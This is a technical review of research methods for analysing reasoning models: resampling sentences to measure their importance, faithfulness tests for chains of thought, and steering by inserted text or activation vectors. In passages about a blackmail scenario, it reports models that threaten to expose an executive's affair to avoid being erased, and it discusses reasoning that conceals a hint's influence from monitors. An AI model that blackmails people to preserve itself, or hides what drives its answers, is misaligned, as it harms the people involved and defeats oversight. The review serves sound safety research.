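importance(S) = KL(answers after T, for every T that differs from S ‖ answers after S)

The cutoff of 0.8 is a median, but the paper is inconsistent about which sentence pairs it covers. The main text takes the median over all sentence pairs in the dataset, while an appendix takes it over pairs of an original sentence and its resample. The appendix is probably right, because two sentences from different parts of a solution would rarely have a similarity as high as 0.8.

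The rollouts that keep one sentence also serve as the rollouts that replace the next one, so a chain of 144 sentences needs about 14,500 rollouts instead of 28,800. The average chain had 4,208 tokens. If a rollout covers half a chain on average, the model must generate about 30 million tokens to analyse one chain.

Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved in 25% to 75% of attempts, and ignored sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer. The method requires answers to vary across rollouts, because no sentence can shift an answer that is already certain. The results therefore describe reasoning on problems that the model solves inconsistently, before its answer is settled.

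### Why sorting the rollouts works like inserting a sentence

In this procedure, the model writes the substitutes, and the researcher sorts the rollouts afterwards. Sorting is often a poor way to find causes. In a hiring task studied by Macar and colleagues, 99% of the chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" end in "no", but the sentence itself has a very small effect because the text before it has usually determined the decision.

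That problem doesn't arise here, because all the rollouts start from the same text. A random draw determines which substitute the model writes, and everything after it depends only on the text so far and on new random draws. Rollouts in which the model happened to write "Let me convert to decimal first" therefore have the same distribution of answers as rollouts in which a researcher typed that sentence:

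P(answer | earlier text, model wrote t) = P(answer | earlier text, researcher inserted t)

Conditioning on the substitute is thus equivalent to intervening on it. The filtered result is an average over the accepted substitutes, weighted by how often the model writes each one. This reasoning requires the filter to depend only on the substitute. If it also depends on later text, the accepted rollouts can differ in ways that the substitute did not cause.

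### How the definition changes the ranking

Bogdan and colleagues had a language model label each sentence by its function. The most common labels were active computation (32.7% of sentences), fact retrieval (20.1%), plan generation (15.5%) and uncertainty management, which includes backtracking (14.0%).

Counterfactual importance ranked types of sentences differently from an older measure based on forced answers. For the older measure, the researcher stops the model before and after a sentence, adds words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and measures how the immediate answer changes. Computation sentences had the largest effect on forced answers, but planning and uncertainty management sentences had higher counterfactual importance than computation and fact retrieval sentences.

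The two measures give different results on the base-16 problem. In the recorded chain, the expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, while the model pursued the answer 20. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting to decimal. Forcing an answer at that point gave an accuracy of 0, because the model had made a plan but had not yet calculated anything.

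Resampling measures where a model's reasoning is likely to go, whereas forcing an early answer measures what the model can already conclude. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, which studies models that decide legal cases, forced early decisions by inserting the word "VERDICT:". The models' decisions often changed late in the reasoning, so an early forced answer can be a poor predictor of the final one.

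The alternatives used to measure counterfactual importance vary with the type of sentence. When resampling, the model usually replaced a computation with another computation but often replaced a plan with a different type of sentence. A plan's score therefore reflects a broader set of alternatives, which may partly explain why it is higher.

A method that doesn't use embeddings partly supports the ranking. Bogdan and colleagues studied attention heads, the components of a language model that determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. They found heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly those involving planning, uncertainty management and self-checking, and rarely computation. But the attention a sentence received was only weakly correlated with its measured effect on later sentences (0.22 on average), and attention also depends on the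 sentence's position in the chain.

### What paraphrases among the substitutes cost

Paraphrases that pass the filter reduce the divergence even more than they reduce the difference in accuracy. In the table, 80% of rollouts are correct after the original sentence or a paraphrase of it, and 40% are correct after substitutes that differ in meaning. Each answer is either right or wrong, and the divergence is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

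| Share of paraphrases among accepted substitutes | Observed accuracy | Difference from 0.80 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| One quarter | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| One half | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If a quarter of the resampled sentences are paraphrases, the difference in accuracy falls by 25% but the divergence falls by 42%, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. This can reverse a ranking. A sentence whose real alternatives are 45% accurate has a smaller effect than the sentence above, but if its sample contains no paraphrases, it scores 0.30 and ranks higher than the sentence above, which scores 0.22.

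The share of paraphrases probably varies between types of sentence. Bogdan and colleagues found that resamples fell below the cutoff most often for planning and uncertainty management sentences, and less often for computation and problem setup. They call a sentence overdetermined if the earlier text constrains the model so much that it usually writes something similar again. When real alternatives are rare, even a fairly good filter lets in many paraphrases for each alternative it finds.

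For example, suppose a filter accepts 90% of real alternatives and 20% of paraphrases. Two sentences have the same true effect of 0.40, but the model writes a real alternative to the plan in 60 of 100 resamples and to the computation in only 10:

| | Plan | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Real alternatives accepted | 54 | 9 |
| Paraphrases accepted | 8 | 18 |
| Paraphrases as a share of accepted substitutes | 13% | 67% |
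| Measured difference in accuracy | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Measured divergence | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The plan now appears about six times as important as the computation, although their effects are equal. The filter may also discard the alternatives that matter most for a computation, because an arithmetic slip can change just one number and embeddings are not very sensitive to such changes. The finding that planning matters more than computation could therefore be partly due to the filter. The size of this bias is unknown because the method sets its cutoff at the median instead of calibrating it on labelled pairs.

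With no filter, the measure compares keeping the sentence with letting the model write anything in its place. If the model tends to repeat the sentence, so that most substitutes are paraphrases, the two distributions of answers are nearly the same and the score is close to zero. That score correctly reflects whether this particular draw mattered, but it underestimates the effect of removing the sentence's content. Bogdan and colleagues suggest instead that the unfiltered version may overestimate the importance of such sentences.

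### When few substitutes remain

The filter may leave only a few rollouts for an overdetermined sentence. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates can vary widely with fewer than about ten substitutes that differ in meaning.

Chance also pushes the divergence upwards, because it can't be negative. If a sentence has no effect, and the researcher compares m rollouts after substitutes with n rollouts after the original, the average measured divergence is approximately:

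(number of possible answers − 1) / 2 × (1/m + 1/n)

With two possible answers and n = 100, the results are:

| Accepted substitutes (m) | Standard error of an accuracy of 0.40 | Average divergence from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.055 |

Averaging over many sentences does not remove this bias. The bias raises the scores of sentences with few accepted substitutes, while paraphrases lower them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. A researcher can estimate the bias by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two groups and averaging the resulting divergences. Subtracting this average from the measured divergence makes comparisons between sentences fairer. When there are only two outcomes, the signed difference between the groups in the rate of one outcome is simpler and doesn't have this bias.

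### Tracing the effect on later sentences

Resampling can also measure how one sentence affects another. The effect of S on a later sentence is how often that sentence, or a similar one, appears in rollouts that keep S, minus how often it appears in rollouts that replace S with a substitute. In a problem about counting the digits 4 and 8 in page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. A sentence that added up the 4s lowered the probability of a later check of the hundreds place by 0.22.

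This use of the 0.8 cutoff is more demanding than the first. The program compares the target with every sentence in the rollout and keeps the best match, so each extra sentence is another chance for an error. If each unrelated sentence has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the cutoff, at least one will exceed it in 63% of rollouts with 100 such sentences. These errors partly cancel when they are equally common in both groups of rollouts, but they matter more when the researcher needs to know whether a particular rollout no longer contains an idea.

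### When a removed idea returns

Replacing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may state the idea later in the rollout. Suppose an idea raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.80 whenever it appears, and the model returns to it in half of the rollouts that follow a substitute sentence. The measured accuracy is then 0.60, the same as if half of the substitutes had been paraphrases of the original.

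*Thought Branches* addresses this with a measure called resilience, the number of times a researcher has to intervene before an idea stays away. Macar and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Have the model write again from the position of the target sentence.
2. Find the new sentence that is most similar to the target.
3. If the similarity is above a cutoff, add one to the count, move to that sentence and have the model write again from there.
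4. Stop when no new sentence exceeds the cutoff, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds.

The cutoff is again the median similarity, this time with an encoder based on BERT. The corrected score, which they call counterfactual++ importance, compares the answers after S with the answers in rollouts where no sentence from that point on is similar to S:

importance++(S) = KL(answers when every later sentence differs from S ‖ answers after S)

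They applied both scores to the blackmail scenario, in which a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that the company will erase it at 5 pm and that the executive in charge of the erasure is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model sorted the responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

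Before the correction, all types of sentence had roughly the same importance. After it, planning sentences, such as those proposing an email that threatens to expose the affair, scored highest. Self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 and were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four rounds. According to the team's presentation, sentences that identify leverage over the executive also scored higher than self-preservation sentences on both resilience and importance.

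### Whether the correction isolates the sentence's effect

The corrected score selects rollouts by their later text, so the earlier argument that sorting equals intervening no longer applies. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 rollouts end in blackmail after a planning sentence, and 60 of 100 also do so after substitutes. Replacing the sentence at that point has no effect. But a model that is heading for blackmail usually states the plan at some later point:

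| Rollouts after a substitute | State the plan later | Never state the plan |
|---|---|---|
| End in blackmail | 54 | 6 |
| Do not end in blackmail | 4 | 36 |

If the researcher keeps only the 42 rollouts that never state the plan, 6 of them (14%) end in blackmail. Comparing this rate with 60% gives a divergence of 0.45, all of which comes from selection.

The resilience algorithm is better than simple selection because it redraws the text from the point where the plan returns instead of discarding the rollout, so the 58 rollouts that return to the plan stay in the sample. If the text before that point has already settled the decision, 54 of the 58 will still end in blackmail after the redraw, so the total remains 60 and the researcher correctly finds no effect.

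Selection can still affect the corrected score, because it excludes rollouts that contain the idea after the last round. The algorithm also moves to the most similar sentence rather than the first one above the cutoff, so it can leave an earlier restatement in the text. Both problems are likely to be worst for ideas that are hard to remove. Macar and colleagues report that critical planning statements are hard to remove but have large effects when removed, and selection could produce the same pattern. The share of rollouts excluded for each type of sentence would indicate how much selection could have contributed.

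A version that redraws at the first restatement and keeps every rollout would measure a well-defined quantity, the effect of preventing the model from expressing an idea from a certain point onwards. This still differs from the effect of one sentence. In the example, the planning sentence has no effect at its own position, but preventing every statement of the plan might stop the blackmail. Researchers need the original score to find the turning points in a chain and the corrected score to learn whether the model relies on an idea.

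The self-preservation result is less vulnerable to selection effects because those sentences disappeared after few rounds. It is also more convincing because the labelling instructions counted plans that emphasised survival as self-preservation, which should have raised the category's score if such plans mattered. With two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points.

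Those values are lower than the 0.01 that chance alone would produce with 100 rollouts per group and two similarly frequent outcomes. This is likely because nearly every rollout at many of these points ended the same way, which would keep the score low for any sentence. Macar and colleagues present the result as a null finding and don't treat it as definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models, though they also found that inserting self-preservation sentences had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

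### Tests with other models and filters

Bogdan and colleagues repeated their analysis on the same ten problems with a different reasoning model, which has 8 billion parameters. Planning and uncertainty management again scored higher than computation and fact retrieval. This suggests that the ranking is not specific to one model, but it doesn't test the filter, because any bias from the embeddings would affect both results.

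*Thought Branches* did change the encoder, and its uncorrected scores were roughly uniform. But the models, the task and the types of sentence changed too, so we can't attribute the difference to the encoder.

*NLA Thought Anchors* applies the method to explanations of a model's internal activations, with 40 rollouts per sentence and the same cutoff of 0.8. The cutoff was the median for resampled sentences in mathematics, so it may not suit other kinds of text. If only a quarter of the substitutes met it, each sentence would have ten left, and estimates become unreliable at about that number.

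Some researchers sort sentences into clusters instead of comparing pairs. *Global CoT Analysis* uses embeddings to group similar reasoning steps across many chains. Macar and colleagues did something similar for the hiring task. For each version of a job application, they generated 500 chains and resampled once from every sentence. They then grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters and calculated the average effect of a cluster C:

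effect(C) = average of [P(yes | text including the sentence) − P(yes | text before it)]

Clustering makes single resamples useful because it averages their effects over many sentences. For one résumé, the cluster containing "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate of "yes" by 7.5 percentage points. But the number of clusters determines which sentences count as the same, and the comparison includes substitutes that repeat the original sentence. Similar sentences can also have different effects in different contexts. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the rate by 2.7 points for one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.3 points for two others.

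A more direct test of the ranking would keep the rollouts and change only the filter. Researchers label the substitutes after the model has written them, so they could relabel the mathematics rollouts using several encoders and cutoffs, a language-model judge and a sample of human ratings. If planning sentences still scored higher than computation sentences when the judge distinguished numbers correctly, the embedding filter could not explain the ranking. If the gap shrank, comparing its size across filters would show how much of the original result came from mislabelled substitutes.

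## Testing whether a stated explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the model's answer. A chain of thought can look sound and still be unfaithful, for example if the answer was already fixed before the model wrote the reasoning. Researchers can't observe the whole process behind an answer, so they edit the reasoning or the question and check whether the model responds as it would if the explanation were faithful. Every such test assumes that the edit either changed the meaning in a particular way or preserved it. If that assumption is wrong, the test can misjudge whether the explanation is faithful.

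| Edit | Expected result if the explanation is faithful | Possible labelling error | False verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a mistake into the reasoning | The answer changes | The "mistake" is a paraphrase or has no bearing on the answer | The model ignores its reasoning |
| Insert an argument for another answer | The model follows the argument or openly rejects it | The argument doesn't support that answer | The model ignores its reasoning |
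| Paraphrase the reasoning | The answer stays the same | The paraphrase drops or alters a step | The wording carries hidden information |
| Add a feature to the question | If the answer changes, the explanation mentions the feature | The explanation mentions it in words that the checker misses | The explanation conceals the feature |
| Ask a related question | A reader of the explanation can predict the answer | The related question is ambiguous | The explanation is misleading |

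### Mistakes and paraphrases in the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed tests that insert mistakes into a model's reasoning or paraphrase it. They mostly tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning averaged four sentences, far shorter than current models' reasoning.

In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error. The model under study then continued the reasoning from there and chose an answer. The score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the positions of the mistake. It was 0.52 for algebra problems and 0.07 for the easiest science questions, so the model seemed to rely on its reasoning much more for algebra.

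Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible. If 20% were implausible and had no effect on the answer, a score of 0.52 would correspond to 0.65 for the plausible ones. The edits could also explain part of the gap between tasks, if convincing mistakes are easier to write in algebra than in science.

A real mistake can also leave the answer unchanged, even when the model follows it. In one problem, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The researchers note that the model often picked the closest option in such cases, which here would have been 7.2%. The test would then have recorded no change. An inserted mistake therefore has to lead to a different answer that the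 model can choose.

Lanham and colleagues used a paraphrase test to check for information hidden in the wording of the reasoning. A language model reworded the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, so it could not steer the text towards the right answer. The model under study then continued from the paraphrase. On almost all tasks, its accuracy hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that the wording was unlikely to explain the benefit of reasoning.

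This conclusion rests on the tasks where reasoning helped. Reasoning raised accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%, so paraphrasing could have lowered it by up to 15 points. On the easiest science questions, accuracy was 96% with or without reasoning, so paraphrasing had no benefit to remove. Paraphrases that altered the meaning would probably have lowered accuracy on algebra, so they are unlikely to have caused the null result. Paraphrases that changed too little are a greater concern, because a hidden code could survive them. In the published example, the paraphrase of one sentence about light and sound waves removed a comma and changed nothing else.

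### Arguments for a wrong answer

A more recent test inserts a whole argument instead of a single mistake. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems from seven tasks. OpenAI's o3 wrote an argument for each problem, guided by three handwritten examples. Each argument had to contain a subtle flaw and lead to one specific wrong answer.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5, checked that each argument was enough to mislead a reader, was coherent apart from the flaw, and contained a flaw that a non-expert might believe. For multiple-choice questions, the argument also had to support only one wrong option. This screening removed 1,313 of the original 8,499 problems. Graduate students then reviewed 70 random samples, two per sample, and agreed with each other on 85.5% of them, though this doesn't show what share of the arguments were valid. Because the reviewers saw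 only about ten samples per task, they could also have missed a problem that affected only one task.

The researchers placed the argument at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. A model passes if it meets three conditions:

1. Without the inserted argument, its reasoning and answer agree.
2. With the argument, its reasoning and answer follow from the argument, or it identifies the flaw before changing course.
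3. The argument changes the conclusion of its reasoning or its final answer.

Han and colleagues excluded cases where the model had already reached the wrong answer the argument supports, because an unchanged answer would then be uninformative. This left 73% of cases overall but only 47% for the task of judging research papers.

In the base-16 problem, the inserted argument could be that five digits of four bits each make 20. A model that would otherwise answer 19 passes if it follows the argument and answers 20. It fails if it reaches 20 in its reasoning but answers 19, because the stated reasoning leaves out the correction.

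Models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because their output became inconsistent after the insertion. Pass rates ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. They averaged 70.2% for legal questions, 28.1% for mathematics and 24.2% for code. Han and colleagues attribute the low rates for mathematics and code to silent corrections, since a model has to repair a local error in those domains to reach a solution.

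The third condition has the odd effect of penalising models that are good at catching errors. Suppose a model writes, "The leading 6 takes only three bits, so 20 is wrong," and answers 19. It has openly explained its correction, but it fails because its conclusion and answer are the same as before. Such cases are probably a minority of failures, because a lack of influence was a less common cause than inconsistency.

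Comparisons between versions of one model are more reliable, because any faulty arguments affect both versions. Adding reinforcement learning to supervised training lowered the pass rate from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The reinforcement learning mainly rewarded correct answers and the right format.

### When removing a step changes nothing

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) edited single steps in the mathematical reasoning of five models. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler such as "Let me think...", or had another model paraphrase it. They also replaced the model's activations (its internal numerical states) for the step with averages from other contexts. They left the rest of the reasoning in place.

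In the vast majority of cases, none of these edits meaningfully changed the model's accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning the model could recover the answer from other steps.

Redundancy can hide an effect. In an invented example for the base-16 problem, the reasoning reaches the answer in two ways, by counting the bits in each digit and by converting the number to decimal.

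| Digit count | Decimal conversion | Share of answers that are 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 96% |
| Removed | Kept | 95% |
| Kept | Removed | 95% |
| Removed | Removed | 30% |

Removing either method alone lowers the share by one point, but removing both lowers it by 66. So the model may have used a step even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. Unlike resampling, these edits also keep later text that may repeat the step's result.

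Nikankin and colleagues also measured how much each edit changed the activations at later steps. Deletion and filler generally changed them more than paraphrasing did. This suggests that the content of a step can affect later processing even when the answer stays the same, although deletion and filler also change the form of the text more.

A paraphrase test is uninformative on its own when several steps of the explanation supply the same information. If the answer stays the same when one of those steps is deleted, it will probably stay the same when that step is paraphrased, whether the model responds to meaning or to wording. The researcher first needs an edit that changes both the meaning and the answer. If no edit to a single step does so, the researcher can try editing every step that supplies the same information.

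For their main analysis, Nikankin and colleagues removed steps in groups, looking for the smallest set that still led to the right answer in at least four of five attempts. With their best method, these sets averaged 18% to 31% of the steps the model wrote up to the point where it could answer reliably. The model may still have used the steps that could be removed. In the base-16 example, a researcher could remove either method as long as the other remained.

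### Whether the explanation mentions a change to the question

Other tests edit the question and let the model write its own reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes tests by Atanasova and colleagues (2023) and Siegel and colleagues (2024). These tests insert words that change the model's answer, then check whether the explanation reflects the insertion. A test by Matton and colleagues (2025) changes concepts in the question instead of single words.

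These tests require judging whether two phrases mean the same thing, because an explanation can mention a feature in other words. If the researcher adds "smoker" to a patient's description and the explanation cites "tobacco use", a search for the inserted word would wrongly count the feature as missing. A looser check might accept "lifestyle factors", which could refer to diet.

Many recent tests add a hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) collected 10,276 cases in which 12 open models switched to the wrong answer that a hint suggested. It then compared ways of deciding whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. One method searched for set phrases and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. Another used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint served as a reason for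 the answer.

| Hints | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Opinions that invite agreement | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Hints involving a grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |

In a typical disputed case, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and writes that it also arrives at B. Young considers both verdicts defensible. The looser standard tests whether a reader could learn of the hint. The stricter one is closer to testing faithfulness, because the model chose B only after the researcher added the hint, which makes its claim to have reached B independently doubtful. Some models might also have switched because of the extra text rather than the hint's content. A paraphrase baseline could help estimate how often this happened. Without human labels, it is unclear how often either method was wrong.

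### Whether a reader can predict the answer to another question

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, judge a model's explanation by how well it helps an observer, another language model, predict what the model will do. The observer reads a question and the model's reasoning and answer, then predicts the model's answer to an altered question. It also makes a prediction without the reasoning, and the gain in accuracy measures how much the reasoning helped.

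The altered questions came from two sources. For some, a program added a cue to the original question, such as the user's opinion or a fake answer key, and the altered question was the same text without the cue. Since the program changed nothing else, the rest of the meaning didn't need checking. For others, a language model wrote a related question by following six handwritten examples, such as one that asked for the least instead of the most. Hase and Potts kept the related questions on which the observer and the model under study disagreed about the right answer.

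This filter removes many questions that the observer could get right without an explanation, such as paraphrases of the original. Including such questions would dilute the measured benefit of the explanation, just as it dilutes an average effect. But two models can also disagree because a question is ambiguous, and a wrong prediction is then weak evidence against the explanation.

Hase and Potts trained models to write explanations that help the observer, and the gains depended strongly on the kind of edit. For cues, they used a score that combines how often the observer detects a cue's influence with how often it raises a false alarm. Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four collections of questions. On one, a set of entailment problems, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. For the related questions written by a language model, the observer's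 accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four collections, that gain came from more predictable answers rather than better explanations.

In a separate experiment, training raised the score from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against one.

In another experiment, the cue appeared only in the altered question, so the model had to guess which cue to discuss, and its explanation did not help if it guessed wrong. No explanation of reasonable length can cover every possible change to a question, so the score depends on which changes the researcher chooses. Researchers should report the score separately for each kind of edit.

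### When measures rank models differently

The choice of measure can change which model looks most faithful. In Young's comparison of 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the phrase search and panel but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth and third, respectively. Both methods evaluate the same reasoning, so the rankings differ only because the methods use different criteria for acknowledging the hint.

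Zaman and Srivastava compared different kinds of test on three small models. At least 80% of the explanations failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. The researchers then tested these explanations in two other ways. They replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and checked whether the answer changed. Separately, they trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer without written reasoning changed. At least half of the testable explanations from Llama-3.2-3B passed the forgetting test. Gemma-3-4B showed the opposite pattern to the Llama models, doing better on the ellipsis test and worse on the forgetting test.

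These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A hint might lead a model to collect only evidence for B. If deleting that evidence changes the answer, the reasoning affected the answer, but someone reading it still wouldn't learn about the hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such an explanation may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. But for someone monitoring a model for outside influence, the omission is the main problem.

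To support their view, they sampled many explanations for each question. When Gemma-3-4B was given a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint was close to 0.9. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations would reach 0.89 with 16 independent attempts, and someone who reads a single explanation from such a model would usually not see the hint mentioned.

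Different ways of scoring the change in a model's answers can also agree. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of faithfulness across languages, used three, and for every intervention the correlation between any two scores was at least 0.67. The choice of formula may therefore matter less than the choice of edit and the definition of faithfulness.

A test of faithfulness can also be compared with expert labels. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 chains of thought and discarded cases on which the experts could not agree. The experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or a one-sided choice of evidence. A model can use a step without writing it down, or write a complete argument that had no influence on its answer. Comparing a test with the labels can therefore show whether it finds the same faults as a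 careful reader, but not what determined the model's answer.

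## Changing a model's behaviour by replacing text

Steering means changing a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers can insert or replace text in the model's reasoning, or add a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. They usually compute the vector from contrasting texts, so both methods depend on how the chosen texts differ in meaning.

### Inserting a sentence into the reasoning

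Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences into a model's chain of thought. They also used a similar scenario about whistleblowing. Each inserted sentence had one of six intended meanings: an alternative option, the consequences of an action, doubt, an ethical consideration, a pause for thought, or a question about the current approach.

The researchers wrote some of the sentences by hand and took others from a different model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in another context. All of these are off-policy. For an on-policy comparison, they used embeddings to choose among sentences that the model wrote at the point of insertion.

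The off-policy sentences hardly changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had larger effects and eliminated the behaviour for some targets. The team inserted sentences at the five most important positions in each chain, but random positions gave a similar pattern.

The team also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it. The model could carry on as before (no effect), mention the new sentence but keep its plan (acknowledgement), or change its plan. The table also includes a later test on mathematics problems and leaves out acknowledgements.

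| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
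| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less often than handwritten ones, mostly because it acknowledged them more often (21.1% against 10.7%). It changed its plan about equally often in response to both, so the local results don't explain why resampled sentences reduced blackmail so much more.

One possible reason is that a change of plan can move a model toward blackmail as well as away from it. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model's reasoning switched from the passcode needed to erase the model to the option of exploiting the executive's affair.

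In mathematics, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. A general request to check the last step makes sense almost anywhere in a calculation. But resampled sentences also had the highest average score for the size of the local change, 3.84 out of 5, against 3.49 for handwritten ones. The two measures conflict, so the mathematics results don't clearly favour either source.

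### Whether plausibility or content explains the difference

According to Macar and colleagues, off-policy sentences have a weak effect because they fit poorly with the model's own reasoning, which can lead the model to ignore or correct them. This explanation assumes that sentences from different sources have the same meaning, but in some of the published examples their meanings differ.

One resampled sentence listed under consequences was "Is there an action required for that?" The model wrote it after noting who had received a news email. The embedding filter accepted the sentence even though it is about whether the email needs a reply and has nothing to do with the consequences of blackmail.

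Sentences can also fit the same label but differ in content. The handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" expresses general doubt. The resampled "However, that's speculative" followed the idea that the executive's lover might have the passcode, so it objects to one specific plan. A specific objection may change a decision more than general doubt, whether it is handwritten or resampled.

Macar and colleagues also had an agent construct sentences using the model's token probabilities, but these sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. The team concludes that matching the model's distribution matters more than the raw probability of the tokens. The result is equally compatible with an effect of content, because a probable sentence can still be vague.

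An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying source and content independently. Suppose the researcher inserts a sentence of doubt in the base-16 problem after the model gives 20 as its answer. The table gives invented shares of rollouts that end in 19. The handwritten sentences mean the same as the resampled ones but use wording that the model would rarely produce.

| Content | Handwritten | Resampled |
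|---|---|---|
| General doubt, such as "I'm not sure about this" | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Specific doubt, such as "Does the leading 6 need four bits?" | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Comparing handwritten general doubt with resampled specific doubt gives a difference of 0.38. Only 0.02 to 0.04 of this comes from whether the text was handwritten or resampled, and the rest comes from whether the doubt was general or specific. Macar and colleagues did not vary these separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed in their experiment.

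### Inserting a longer passage

Off-policy text can have a large effect when there is more of it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different action, and then immediately measured the probability of each action. Across 396 such pairs, the action that matched the transplanted reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action that matched the prompt. This held even when the researchers transplanted only the first tenth of the reasoning.

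Macar and colleagues found a more gradual effect with multiple-choice questions. They selected 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a model more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and inserted its opening sentences after the same question with the hint removed. The share of rollouts ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they inserted more sentences. Testing one sentence at a time could miss most of this influence.

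### Adding a direction to the activations

A steering vector is usually the average difference between a model's activations on texts with a feature and on texts without it:

v = average of [activations on the positive text − activations on the negative text]

The researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations during generation. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two common versions. Activation Addition uses one pair of texts and adds the vector at one token. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every token the model generates.

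The vector includes every consistent difference between the positive and negative texts, intended or not. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a pair meant to isolate formality: "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and "Text a friend about how the quarter went." The two texts also differ in medium and recipient.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, one for formality and one for whether the text is a work email. The formality difference is (1, 0) and the email difference is (0, 0.6), so this pair gives the vector (1, 0.6). Adding it makes the model's text more formal and also more like a work email.

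Balanced pairs remove the second part. If half of the pairs contrast a formal email with an informal text message, and half contrast a formal text message with an informal email, the average is:

½ × (1, 0.6) + ½ × (1, −0.6) = (1, 0)

If 90% of the pairs are of the first kind, the average is (1, 0.48), so a few reversed pairs are not enough to cancel the email difference. That difference must also be equally large in both kinds of pair to cancel.

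Another method keeps everything except the target feature the same within each pair. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 subjects for each concept. These pairs control for the subject, but the steering vector may partly represent the words "happy" and "sad" rather than the emotions.

### How the choice of texts changes the vector

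Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence for balancing in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They steered models towards ten concepts, using either texts with a natural mix of topics or texts of which about 90% came from one group of topics. For a vector based on average differences, the score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the unbalanced texts, on a scale from 0 to 2. The score combines how well the output expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how well it reads. The unbalanced texts also turned the vector towards the topic, giving it a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction.

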